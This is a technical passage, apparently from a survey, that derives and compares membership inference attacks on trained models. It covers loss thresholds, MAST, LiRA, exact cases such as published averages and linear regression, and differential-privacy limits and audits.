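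They gained more by using a shadow model to choose a separate confidence threshold for each class, which raised accuracy from 64.7% to 67.8%. They reasoned that a model trained on unequal numbers of records per class will be more confident about some classes than others. Carlini and colleagues tried per-class thresholds on other models and found no improvement in balanced accuracy or in TPR at low FPR. This may be partly because the classes in the CIFAR datasets are equal in size.

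### Deriving a loss threshold from the ratio

So far the loss has only been a plausible thing to threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues derive it from the likelihood ratio itself, starting from an assumption about training. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different parameters θ. They assume that the probability density of θ is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of θ on the training set) / T)

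The temperature T controls the amount of chance. At a low T, training almost always ends at parameters that fit the data nearly as well as possible. At a high T, it often ends elsewhere. (How well this describes the training of real neural networks is an empirical matter.)

Suppose the attacker knows all the training data except whether the target record z is included. Let p_rest(θ) be the density of the parameters when the developer trains on the rest alone. This is the out-distribution. Adding z to the training set adds ℓ(θ, z), the loss of θ on z, to the total, so the density gains a factor of exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). The new density must still integrate to one, so we divide by a constant N(z):

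f_out(θ) = p_rest(θ)

f_in(θ) = exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) · p_rest(θ) / N(z)

N(z) = ∫ exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) · p_rest(t) dt

In the ratio, p_rest(θ) cancels:

f_in(θ) / f_out(θ) = exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / N(z)

Sablayrolles and colleagues write N(z) as a loss, τ(z) = −T ln N(z). The logarithm of the ratio is then

ln ratio = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

This is the score in their Theorem 2. The term τ(z), which they call the typical loss of the record, is a kind of average of the record's loss over models trained without it that gives extra weight to models with low losses. The attacker should answer "member" when the observed loss is far enough below τ(z). Their Theorem 1 is Bayes' rule. It adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the log ratio, converts the sum into a probability of membership, and averages over what the rest of the training data might be.

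For example, suppose that half of the models trained without the record have a loss of 0.1 on it and half have a loss of 0.5, and that T = 0.2. Then N(z) = ½(e^(−0.5) + e^(−2.5)) = 0.344, and the typical loss is 0.213, which is below the average of 0.3. The ratio is e^((0.213 − 0.1)/0.2) = 1.76 for an observed loss of 0.1 and 0.24 for a loss of 0.5. Training on the record therefore raises the probability of the low loss from 50% to 88%, and the best advantage is 0.38. At T = 1 the best advantage is only 0.10, because a single record has less influence on the result when training is more random.

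The attacker in this derivation may read all the parameters, yet the best rule uses them only to compute the loss on one record. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that white-box access gives no benefit over seeing the loss. This follows strictly only if the attacker knows the rest of the training data. Otherwise the attacker has to average over the possible sets of other members, and the parameters are evidence about which sets are likely. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) include this averaging in a version of the theorem for records linked in a network, weighting each set by its probability given the model. They cannot compute those probabilities exactly, so one of their approximations ignores the model when weighting the sets.

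### From the typical loss to a constant

Nobody can calculate τ(z) exactly for a neural network either, because it is an average over all the models that training might have produced. Sablayrolles and colleagues simplify it in two steps. They first assume that models trained on different samples of the population behave alike, so that the typical loss depends on the record but not on the rest of the training data. The attacker can then estimate it from reference models and use the score

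τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)

They call this attack MAST. (Their formula for the simplified τ omits the factor −T from Theorem 2, apparently by mistake.) They then replace τ(z) with the same constant for every record. A constant doesn't affect the order of the scores, so the resulting attack, which they call MALT, is the loss-threshold attack. A shared cut-off on the loss is therefore optimal under their assumptions if all records have the same typical loss.

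To test MAST on CIFAR-10, Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 30 reference models, each on 15,000 of 30,000 images, so each image was in about half of the training sets. For each image, they chose the loss threshold that best separated the models trained on it from the rest. This threshold differs slightly from the typical loss in Theorem 2, which involves only models trained without the record. MAST had an accuracy of 77.6%, against 77.1% for MALT, which uses one threshold for all images. The estimated thresholds were all close to one central value, so using a different one for each image changed little. Per-record thresholds helped much more in a simulation with Gaussian data. Accuracy may also have been the wrong measure, because Carlini and colleagues later found that MAST identified 1.7% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, while the loss threshold identified none.

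### The route of Ye and colleagues

Ye and colleagues derive a constant threshold differently, in their Lemma 4.1. They consider the random-record game, where the record's frequency cancels and the ratio compares the average density of the model θ over training sets that contain z with its average density over random training sets.

They make the same assumption about the parameters as Sablayrolles and colleagues, but they handle N(z) in another way. Losses are never negative, so N(z) is at most 1, and dropping it from the denominator gives a lower bound:

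f_in(θ) / f_out(θ) ≥ exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T)

They then assume that a training set of n − 1 random records produces about the same distribution of models as one of n records. If we treat the bound as the ratio itself, the best rule is to answer "member" when the loss is below a constant.

Ye and colleagues warn that the lemma is "not an optimality guarantee", since its assumptions may fail and its approximations are accurate only for large training sets. The weakest step is treating the bound as the ratio, which more data doesn't fix. The bound equals the true ratio multiplied by exp(−τ(z)/T), so the two are close only for records on which almost every model has a loss near zero. In the example above, with T = 0.2 and a loss of 0.1, the bound is 0.61 and the true ratio is 1.76. The lemma leaves out the difficulty of the record, which MAST tries to estimate.

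Their own attacks all compare the loss with a threshold, but each successive attack bases the threshold on more of what the attacker knows.

| Attack | Cut-off depends on | Losses from which the attacker sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| S | the record's label | fresh records with that label, on shadow models |
| P | the target model | fresh records, on the target model itself |
| R | the record | the target record, on reference models trained without it |
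| D | the record and the target model | the target record, on imitations of the target model trained without it |

In each case the attacker collects losses of non-members and sets the threshold so that a fraction α of them fall below it, which fixes the FPR at about α. Attack P needs no extra training. For attack D, the attacker labels fresh records with the target model's predicted probabilities and trains new models on them (distillation). These models should resemble what the target model would have been without the target record.

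They compared the attacks on 500 members and 500 non-members of a shopping-record model. At an FPR of about 5%, attacks S and P each found 6.6% of the members, hardly better than guessing, while R found 20.4% and D found 18.0%. At an FPR of about 30%, S found 57.6%, P 59.2%, R 73.0% and D 78.0%. They attribute D's slightly lower result than R's at the low FPR to its imperfect imitation of the target model. The members that R reliably found but S and P missed had higher losses than those S and P found. A loss threshold shared by many records has to be low enough to exclude the easy non-members, and hard members rarely have losses that low.

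### Two records, one threshold

We can calculate how much a shared threshold weakens the attack in a simple case. Suppose that the attacker faces two records equally often, and that the logit score of each follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The easy record has a mean score of 4 in models trained without it and 5 in models trained with it. The hard record has means of −2 and 2. Training on the easy record therefore raises the typical confidence on it from about 98.2% to 99.3%, while training on the hard record raises it from 12% to 88%. The typical loss on the hard record is 0.127 in models trained with it, seven times the typical loss on the easy record in models trained without it.

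For normal distributions with the same variance σ², the log ratio is a straight line in the score s:

ln ratio = (in-mean − out-mean) · (s − midpoint of the two means) / σ²

This gives s − 4.5 for the easy record and 4s for the hard one. With a cut-off of 1 on the ratio, the attacker answers "member" when s is above 4.5 for the easy record and above 0 for the hard one. The advantages are 0.38 and 0.95, or 0.67 on average. The best shared threshold on s is almost exactly 0, and its average advantage is 0.48. At that threshold the attacker still has an advantage of about 0.95 on the hard record, but labels the easy record a member almost every time and so has almost no advantage on it.

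| Attack | Best advantage | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off on the ratio | 0.67 | 43% |
| Separate threshold for each record, same FPR on each | 0.59 | 42% |
| Score minus the record's midpoint, one cut-off | 0.67 | 19% |
| Best rule on the score alone | 0.53 | 2.9% |
| One threshold on the score | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Correct classification (with two labels) | 0.48 | 0.19% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the ratio test has a cut-off of about 34, so it classifies the hard record as a member above a score of 0.88 and the easy record only above 8.03. Almost all of its allowed false positives then occur on the hard record, where allowing them gains the most true positives. The shared threshold has to rise to 6.88 to keep the easy record from causing too many false positives. It detects 3% of the easy members and practically none of the hard ones, which almost never score that high.

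A separate threshold for each record, as in attack R, recovers nearly everything that the shared threshold loses. It does slightly worse than the ratio test because it allows the same FPR on the easy record as on the hard one, though it catches only 1.8% of members on the easy record. Subtracting the midpoint, which is close to how Sablayrolles and colleagues set their thresholds in practice, gives the best possible advantage but less than half the TPR at low FPR. In their formula, the log ratio falls by 1/T per unit of loss for every record, so correcting for each record's typical loss is enough. Here the log ratio rises four times as fast with the score for the hard record as for the easy one, and subtraction does not correct for this difference.

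The easy record also shows that a model can leak membership without overfitting in the usual sense. With two labels, a positive score means a correct classification, and models almost always classify this record correctly, whether or not they trained on it. The correctness attack therefore has no advantage on this record, but the ratio test has an advantage of 0.38.

The fourth row of the table shows the best "marginal" attack in the example, in which the attacker sees the score but doesn't know which record it belongs to. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) uses "marginal" for attacks with a constant threshold. If we average the densities of the two records, the ratio is 28.9 at a score of about 1.1, because that score is common for the hard record as a member and rare otherwise. The ratio falls to 0.74 at a score of 4, which is typical of the easy record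 as a non-member, and then rises again. The rule that maximizes the advantage answers "member" for scores between 0 and 3.15 and above 4.44. No single threshold can do this, so a shared threshold can do worse than the best attack that uses only the score.

### When a threshold fails for a single record

Thresholding the score gives the likelihood-ratio test at every FPR if the ratio never falls as the score rises or, equivalently, never rises as the loss rises. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood ratio. Without it, some lower score has a higher ratio than some higher score. If the likelihood-ratio threshold k lies between those two ratios, the optimal test labels the lower score "member" and the higher one "non-member", which is impossible for a rule that predicts "member" above a score threshold.

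The condition always holds under the assumption of Sablayrolles and colleagues when the rest of the data is known, because the log ratio then decreases linearly with the loss. It also holds in the linear-regression case of *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, where the best threshold is the loss below which a fraction α of the record's out-distribution lies. Attack R uses the same threshold.

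For normal distributions, the condition holds if the two variances are equal and the in-mean is higher. If the variances differ, the log ratio is a parabola, which always turns around somewhere. Suppose a record's score has mean 2 and variance 4 in models trained without it, and mean 4 and variance 1 in models trained with it. Training raises the score and also makes it more consistent. The log ratio is

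ln ratio = −0.375 s² + 3.5 s − 6.807

which is positive only for scores between 2.76 and 6.57. A very high score is thus evidence against membership, because the wide out-distribution produces scores above 6.57 more often than the narrow in-distribution does.

If the attacker cares only about the advantage, this hardly matters. The two-sided rule has an advantage of 0.547 and the best one-sided threshold has 0.541, since few models score above 6.57, whether or not they were trained on the record. At an FPR of 0.1%, the one-sided threshold must be 8.18 and catches 0.0015% of members, while random guessing would catch 0.1%. The likelihood-ratio test outputs "member" only in a narrow band of scores around 4.67, where the ratio peaks at 3.9, and catches 0.39%. No attack on this score could do better, so this record is fairly safe from confident accusations. However, an auditor who used only a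 threshold would underestimate its leakage at that FPR by a factor of more than 200.

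## Cases where the best attack can be calculated exactly

An attack on a neural network can fail because the output contains little information about membership, or because the attacker estimated the two distributions badly. In a few simple settings we can write the distributions down, which rules out the second reason and shows what makes a record easy to detect.

### Publishing an average

Suppose a hospital publishes the average of d measurements over n patients. The attacker knows the target patient's measurements z, and also the mean µⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each measurement in the population. If the data are normally distributed and the target is not among the n patients, the published average of measurement j is normal with mean µⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ/√n. If the target takes the place of one of the n patients, the mean moves by (zⱼ − µⱼ)/n and the spread hardly changes.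 Measured in standard deviations, the shift is (zⱼ − µⱼ)/(σⱼ√n). If the measurements are independent, the squared shifts add up to

m = (1/n) · Σⱼ ((zⱼ − µⱼ)/σⱼ)²

The log of the likelihood ratio is then normal with variance m, and its mean is m/2 for members and −m/2 for non-members. The best attack has

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √m)

advantage = 2Φ(√m/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Azize and Basu prove that the same formulas hold for independent measurements that are not normal, if n and d are both large.

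The sum in m is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record is from the population average in standard deviations. A patient with unusual measurements is therefore easier to detect than one with ordinary values. The squared distance averages d over the population, so a typical record has m = d/n. Azize and Basu simulated 1,000 records with 5,000 yes/no attributes each, so a typical record has m = 5, and the best attack on it has an advantage of 0.74. For two other records, with m = 3.42 and m = 7.75, the formula gives advantages of 0.64 and 0.84. The simulated ROC curves closely followed the predicted ones.

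Sablayrolles and colleagues used the same kind of data to compare a single loss threshold with a separate threshold for each record (their MALT and MAST attacks). They drew 100 records with 2,000 independent normal attributes of variance 1. The "model" is the average θ of the members, and a record's loss is half its squared distance from θ. With n members, the typical loss of a record z is

τ(z) = n/(2(n + 1)) · ‖z − µ‖²

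and the shared threshold replaces ‖z − µ‖² with its average, 2,000. In their plots, the per-record thresholds separate members from non-members much better.

If all 100 records are members, membership lowers a record's loss by about 20. But losses also vary between records, with a standard deviation of about 32, because some records are farther from µ than others. A shared threshold therefore has an advantage of only about 0.25 and finds under 1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Subtracting each record's typical loss leaves only the variation caused by the other members, which has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The advantage then rises to 0.97, and the attack finds 92% of members at the same FPR.

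### Linear regression

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* fixes the target record and draws the other n − 1 records at random. Each random record has p normally distributed features and a label that is a linear function of them plus noise with standard deviation σ. The developer fits the model by least squares, and the attacker sees the squared error on the target record.

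Two properties of the target matter. Its own error u is its label minus the value that the true linear relation predicts. Its leverage h is the squared Mahalanobis distance of its features from the population. Training on a record pulls the fitted model towards it, and the pull is stronger for records with unusual features. If n − p is large, including the record multiplies its loss by

c² = ((n − p)/(n − p + h))²

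Let F(x) be the fraction of models trained without the record whose loss on it is below x. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate α sets the threshold at F⁻¹(α), and

TPR = F(F⁻¹(α)/c²)

The training set size, number of features and noise level are the same for every record, so records differ in exposure only because of u and h. Training on a record lowers its loss by about 2u²h/(n − p) on average, and this reduction shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows.

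For example, let n − p = 1,000 and p = 100, so that a typical record has a leverage of about 100.

| Record's own error | Leverage | Best advantage of a loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.05 |
| σ | 100 | 0.13 |
| 3σ | 100 | 0.35 |
| σ | 400 | 0.24 |

Tripling the error or doubling the distance of the features (which quadruples the leverage) increases the advantage by a factor of roughly two or more. When the error is large, the best attack approximately follows the curve for the published average, with √m replaced by (|u|/σ) · √(h/(n − p)).

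The paper's assumption that the likelihood ratio falls steadily as the loss rises is only approximately true. For the second record in the table, the ratio is 1.1 at a loss of zero, rises to 1.4 at a loss of 0.23σ², then falls. About 5% of models trained without this record have a loss below 0.23σ² on it. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best test accepts a band of losses around that value and finds 0.14% of members, while the loss threshold finds 0.11%. For the record with an error of 3σ, the initial rise in the ratio matters only at FPRs below one in a million.

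The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so the same idea gives a rough measure of exposure for them. The paper's scores combine a record's error with its leverage, calculated from the features that the earlier layers pass to the last one, and require a single trained model. The researchers compared these scores with LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, which fits normal curves to the outputs of reference models trained with and without the record. They trained 200 reference models for each task, found the 1% of records that LiRA identified most reliably, and counted how many of these were in the top 5% by their own score. A random 5% of records would include 5% of them on average.

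| Data and model | Found by the loss | Found by the leverage-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, linear layer on fixed features | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Film-review sentences, fully fine-tuned BERT | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| Film-review sentences, linear layer on fixed BERT | 10.7% | 8.2% |

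The score usually identified exposed records better than the loss did, sometimes by a wide margin, and computing it was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the reference models. But it missed most of the exposed records on CIFAR-100 and on the sentences, so it is useful for choosing which records to test first but can't replace the attack.

### Fine-tuning

Developers often take a network trained on a large public dataset and train only a new last layer on their own data. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified version of this. Each class has S training examples, which are vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the class's true mean M and covariance matrix Σ. The classifier averages the S examples of each class and scores a new example x for each class by its inner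 product with that class's average.

If x is not a training example, its score for its own class is normal with variance xᵀΣx/S. If x is one of the S examples, it contributes 1/S of the average and moves the mean score by ⟨x, x − M⟩/S. In standard deviations, the shift is

|⟨x, x − M⟩| / (√S · √(xᵀΣx))

The score is normal with and without x, so LiRA with unlimited reference models is exactly the likelihood-ratio test. Its TPR is Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + shift). When the shift is small, this gives

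TPR − FPR ≈ shift · φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The excess of TPR over FPR therefore falls as 1/√S, and four times as many examples per class halve it. At low FPRs the fall is steeper until the shift is small. At an FPR of 0.1%, reducing the shift from 1 to 0.5 lowers the TPR from 1.8% to 0.48%, which cuts the excess by a factor of more than four.

Tobaben and colleagues tested the prediction by training last layers for a large image network on several datasets and attacking them with LiRA using 256 reference models. They fitted the logarithm of TPR − FPR as a linear function of the logarithms of the number of examples per class and the number of classes. At an FPR of 0.1%, the fit explained 93% of the variation. At higher FPRs, the slope for examples per class was close to the predicted −0.5. Vulnerability also rose with the number of classes,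 which the simplified model doesn't predict.

Tobaben and colleagues then measured the TPR for each record separately on Patch Camelyon, a set of medical images with two classes. For three quantiles of the records, ranked by exposure, the slopes were −0.56, −0.57 and −0.48. For the most exposed record, the slope was only −0.27, so halving its excess TPR would take about 13 times as many examples. The simplified model predicts the same rate of decline for every record, so it underestimates the risk to outliers. The fitted line also underestimated the vulnerability of networks trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues point out that in such networks the shift may not go to zero as the dataset grows.

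### Ceilings from differential privacy

The formulas so far apply to particular models. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits every membership attack on a model, whatever the attack uses. A randomised training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set O of possible outputs,

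P(output in O, trained on D) ≤ e^ε · P(output in O, trained on D′) + δ

Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Let D contain the target record, let D′ be the same dataset without it, and let O be the outputs on which some attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This holds for every choice of the other training records, so it also holds on average over them. The same limit applies to an attacker who sees only one confidence, because the training data affect the confidence only through the model.

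Swapping D and D′ and taking O to be the outputs on which the attack answers "non-member" gives a second inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. The advantage is largest where both inequalities are equalities. There the FPR and the miss rate are both (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1), so

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0, the ceilings are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
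|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

When δ = 0, the likelihood ratio never exceeds e^ε. The precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for requires a ratio of at least 171, so no attack can reach it if ε is below about 5.1. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding normal noise. If one record can change a published quantity by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation s, the attacker's easiest case is telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean Δ, as Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, explain. With µ = Δ/s, the likelihood ratio rises with the output, so the best test is a threshold on it, and

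TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + µ)

At µ = 1, the best possible advantage is 0.38 and the best TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 1.8%. A single pair (ε, δ) describes this protection poorly. For example, the mechanism with µ = 1 satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy both with ε = 1 and δ = 0.127 and with ε = 3 and δ = 0.0015. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first pair allows a TPR of 13% and the second allows 2.2%, both above the true limit of 1.8%. The exact curve is the lowest limit from all valid pairs at each FPR.

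Kaissis and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows the rest of the data but not the target record, and so doesn't know which way the record would move the output. The best attack is then to look for large deviations in either direction. At µ = 1, not knowing the direction reduces the best advantage from 0.38 to 0.21 and the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 1.8% to 1.1%.

The hospital's average follows the same curve with µ = √m, although the hospital adds no noise, because the other patients' data act as noise. Azize and Basu call this inherent privacy. It is weaker than differential privacy because it depends on the attacker not knowing the other patients' data. An attacker who knows all the other patients' data can subtract them from the average and see whether the target is there. Adding noise helps even against this attacker. If every measurement has variance σ², adding noise of variance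 γ²/n to each average multiplies m by σ²/(σ² + γ²) for an attacker who doesn't know the other patients' data.

For two-class fine-tuning without added noise, Tobaben and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements to estimate how many examples per class would bring LiRA's TPR down to the maximum that differential privacy allows at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For an average record, they estimated 160 at an FPR of 10% and 19,000 at an FPR of 0.1%. For the most exposed record, they estimated 7 million even at an FPR of 10%. The differential privacy limit applies to all attacks, but these estimates are only for LiRA.

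### How close audits come to the ceiling

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds normal noise. A mathematical analysis of all the steps gives a value of ε that is certain to be large enough, but might be much larger than necessary. Auditors check this by attacking the model. Rearranging the first inequality gives

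ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If an attack finds 10% of members at an FPR of 1% and δ is negligible, the true ε is at least 2.3. Real audits also have to allow for chance in the measured rates. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) describes the standard black-box procedure, in which the auditor creates a record that should be easy to detect, called a canary, trains many models with and without it, and compares their losses on it.

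According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), the first audit of DP-SGD, in 2019, found a large gap between the leakage it could measure and the proven limit. Later audits closed the gap by giving the attacker more power. A white-box auditor sees the model after every training step. A hidden-state auditor sees only the final model but can interfere with the training steps. A black-box auditor can only insert canaries before training and query the final model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) concludes that audits now come within about 30% of the proven ε in many of these settings.

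Most of these audits need hundreds or thousands of training runs. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a white-box audit planted many canaries in a single run and assumed the combined evidence follows a normal distribution. It reached 63% to 84% of the proven ε. It also exposed mistakes in the code, such as training for twice as many steps without increasing the noise.

The black-box results are closest to the single-query attacker, but they need more caution. One nearly tight audit, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, started training from parameters chosen to make the canary as visible as possible. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) re-examines this audit and another that also observes only the final model. In both, the auditors tried many thresholds and reported the highest lower bound, using the same scores to choose the threshold and to calculate the bound.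 Some thresholds look good by luck, so this can overstate the leakage. Even without this error, a tight audit would only show that planted records can reach the ceiling in the worst conditions, and an ordinary patient's record may leak far less.

### When attributes depend on each other

The formula for the hospital's average and the likelihood ratio for DNA mixtures both multiply the evidence from separate attributes, which is correct only if the attributes are independent. In *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they are dependent.

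The simplest example has 25 yes/no attributes, of which the last 12 are copies of the thirteenth. An attacker who assumes independence counts the thirteenth attribute 13 times. Suppose that 20% of the population and 25% of the dataset have it. For a target who has it, the correct factor is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, but the attacker multiplies by 1.25¹³, which is about 18. This weak clue then outweighs the first 12 attributes, which contain most of the information. The attacker can fix this by ignoring the copies, but only if they know which attributes are copies. In a variant where a coin flip decides which half of the attributes repeats, an attacker who guessed the wrong half did worse than chance.

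Real attributes are usually related in less obvious ways, as age, job and income are. Oakley and colleagues therefore modeled the population as a Bayesian network, which specifies which attributes depend on which others and with what probabilities. Their attack compares how likely the published averages are if one of the n records is the target with how likely they are if all n are random draws from the network. They prove that this attack makes the same decisions as the correct likelihood-ratio test when the attributes are independent and in the two examples with copies.

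On several standard networks, they compared the attack with the ratio that assumes independence, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Population | Ratio assuming independence | Attack using the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Copied attributes | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 0.652 | 0.763 |
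| Earthquake | 0.534 | 0.594 |
| Cancer | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 0.851 | 0.906 |
| Survey | 0.839 | 0.837 |

The loss depends on how strongly the attributes are related. On the Sachs network, using the dependence gained two to three percentage points when the published attributes were only loosely connected, and four to five when they were strongly connected. The attacker doesn't need to know the network beforehand. On the Asia network, an attacker who learned the network's diagram and probabilities from only 10 outside records scored 0.770, against 0.689 for the ratio that assumes independence.

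These are small problems, with at most 25 attributes and fewer records than attributes. The exact calculation quickly becomes slower as the number of records grows, especially when many attributes are connected. Assuming independence is therefore convenient for large datasets, but it may lead an auditor to underestimate the risk to the people in them.

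## Experiments that estimate the ratio with reference models

An attacker who can train similar networks can sample from both the in-distribution and the out-distribution of a neural network's output, even though neither can be written down. In LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the attacker uses these samples to estimate the two distributions separately for each target record, then applies the likelihood-ratio test to the estimates.

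### LiRA step by step

LiRA replaces the model's parameters with one score, so the attacker only has to estimate two one-dimensional distributions. The attack has five steps.

1. The attacker draws random training sets from the population and trains N reference models on them, copying the target model's architecture and training procedure. Half of the training sets include the target record and half don't.
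2. The attacker queries every reference model with the target record and converts each true-label confidence p to the logit score ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker calculates the mean µ_in and standard deviation σ_in of the scores from models trained with the record, and µ_out and σ_out from models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model once with the record and converts its confidence to a score s.
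5. The attacker divides the density of s under a normal distribution with mean µ_in and standard deviation σ_in by its density under one with µ_out and σ_out, and answers "member" if the ratio exceeds the cut-off.

A normal distribution is fixed by its mean and variance, so the attacker needs only four numbers per record. The log of the ratio is

ln ratio = ln(σ_out / σ_in) + (s − µ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (s − µ_in)² / (2σ_in²)

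Training hundreds of new models for every record would take far too much compute, so Carlini and colleagues trained each reference model on a random half of a dataset. Every record was then in half of the training sets, and the same models could be used for all records.

Suppose the models trained with a record have a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the models trained without it have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A typical model is 99.3% confident in the true label if it trained on the record and 88% confident if it didn't. The target model is 99% confident, which is a score of 4.6. The density of scores at 4.6 is 0.368 for models trained with the record and 0.059 for models trained without it, so the ratio is 6.2.

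This is moderate evidence of membership. An attacker with even prior odds would put the probability at 86%. But an attacker who tolerates an FPR of only 0.1% on this record needs a ratio of about 46, or a score of at least 6.63. Only 5.1% of the models trained on the record score that high.

In the example, the scores vary less among models trained with the record than among models trained without it. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this variance contraction and treat it as a second sign of membership, alongside the higher average. LiRA uses both signs because it fits a separate variance to each distribution. An attack that only measures how far the score lies above some typical value uses just the higher average.

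### The offline version

The online attack, as described so far, needs models trained on the target record. Someone who receives a new name to check has to train new models. Carlini and colleagues therefore also proposed an offline attack, which uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them in advance. The attacker estimates µ_out and σ_out and computes the probability that a normal variable with these parameters is below s:

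offline score = Φ((s − µ_out) / σ_out)

One minus this score is a one-sided p-value, the probability that a model trained without the record would score at least as high as the target model. In the example it is 4.2%.

A p-value measures how surprising the output would be for a non-member, but not whether it would be less surprising for a member. Suppose a second record has the same out-distribution, but training on it raises the mean score only from 2 to 2.3 and leaves the spread unchanged. A score of 4.6 still has a p-value of 4.2%, but the likelihood ratio is now 1.4 instead of 6.2. The offline attack ranks the two records equally, although the score is good evidence of membership for the first record and almost no evidence for the second.

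The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore doesn't cover the offline attack directly, but *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attack is optimal for a single record if both distributions are normal with equal variances and the attacker tests in the direction of the in-mean. If the variances differ, the ratio reverses direction at some score. In the first example, it peaks at a score of 7.4, and a score of 12 would be evidence against membership. Models almost never score that high, so the attacker loses practically nothing, and the offline attack also finds 5.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The attacker loses more by comparing different records.

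The offline score has an advantage for measuring risk, because it gives every record the same standard normal out-distribution, so one cut-off gives the same FPR on each record. With LiRA's ratio, one cut-off gives very different FPRs on different records, and the overall FPR is only their average. Using 4,096 reference models and an FPR of 1%, Jälkö and colleagues compared the pooled TPR, which uses one cut-off for all records, with the average of the TPRs measured record by record. The pooled TPR was higher than the average in every setting, as the lemma predicts. It fairly measures an attacker's success across many people, but it overstates the attacker's average success per person when each person's FPR must stay at 1%.

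### What the attack achieved

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and WikiText-103, a collection of English text for which the models were small GPT-2 language models. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, they trained 64. They repeated each attack ten times, except on ImageNet.

| | Loss-threshold attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
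| CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.001% FPR | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.001% FPR | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| WikiText-103, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| WikiText-103, balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA's balanced accuracy is less than five percentage points higher than that of a loss-threshold attack, but its TPR at a low FPR is 8.4%, compared with 0%. A low loss often means only that a picture is easy to classify. LiRA compares the target model's score on each picture with the scores that reference models give the same picture, so an easy picture needs a score that is unusually high for that picture before the ratio becomes large.

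The image results in the table use 18 versions of each picture, made by flipping and shifting it, so they are not strictly single-query results. With one query, LiRA found 5.6% of members on CIFAR-10 and 24.1% on CIFAR-100, and these are the figures to compare with the single-query theory. The results at 0.001% FPR are also less certain than they look, because each CIFAR-10 model had 25,000 non-members. At that FPR, this allows only 0.25 false positives per model, or 2.5 over all ten repetitions.

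Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 256 models, using each in turn as the target and the rest as reference models. They queried 18 versions of each image. The gap between the two attacks remained, with LiRA finding 10.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1% and a single threshold for all records finding 0.1%.

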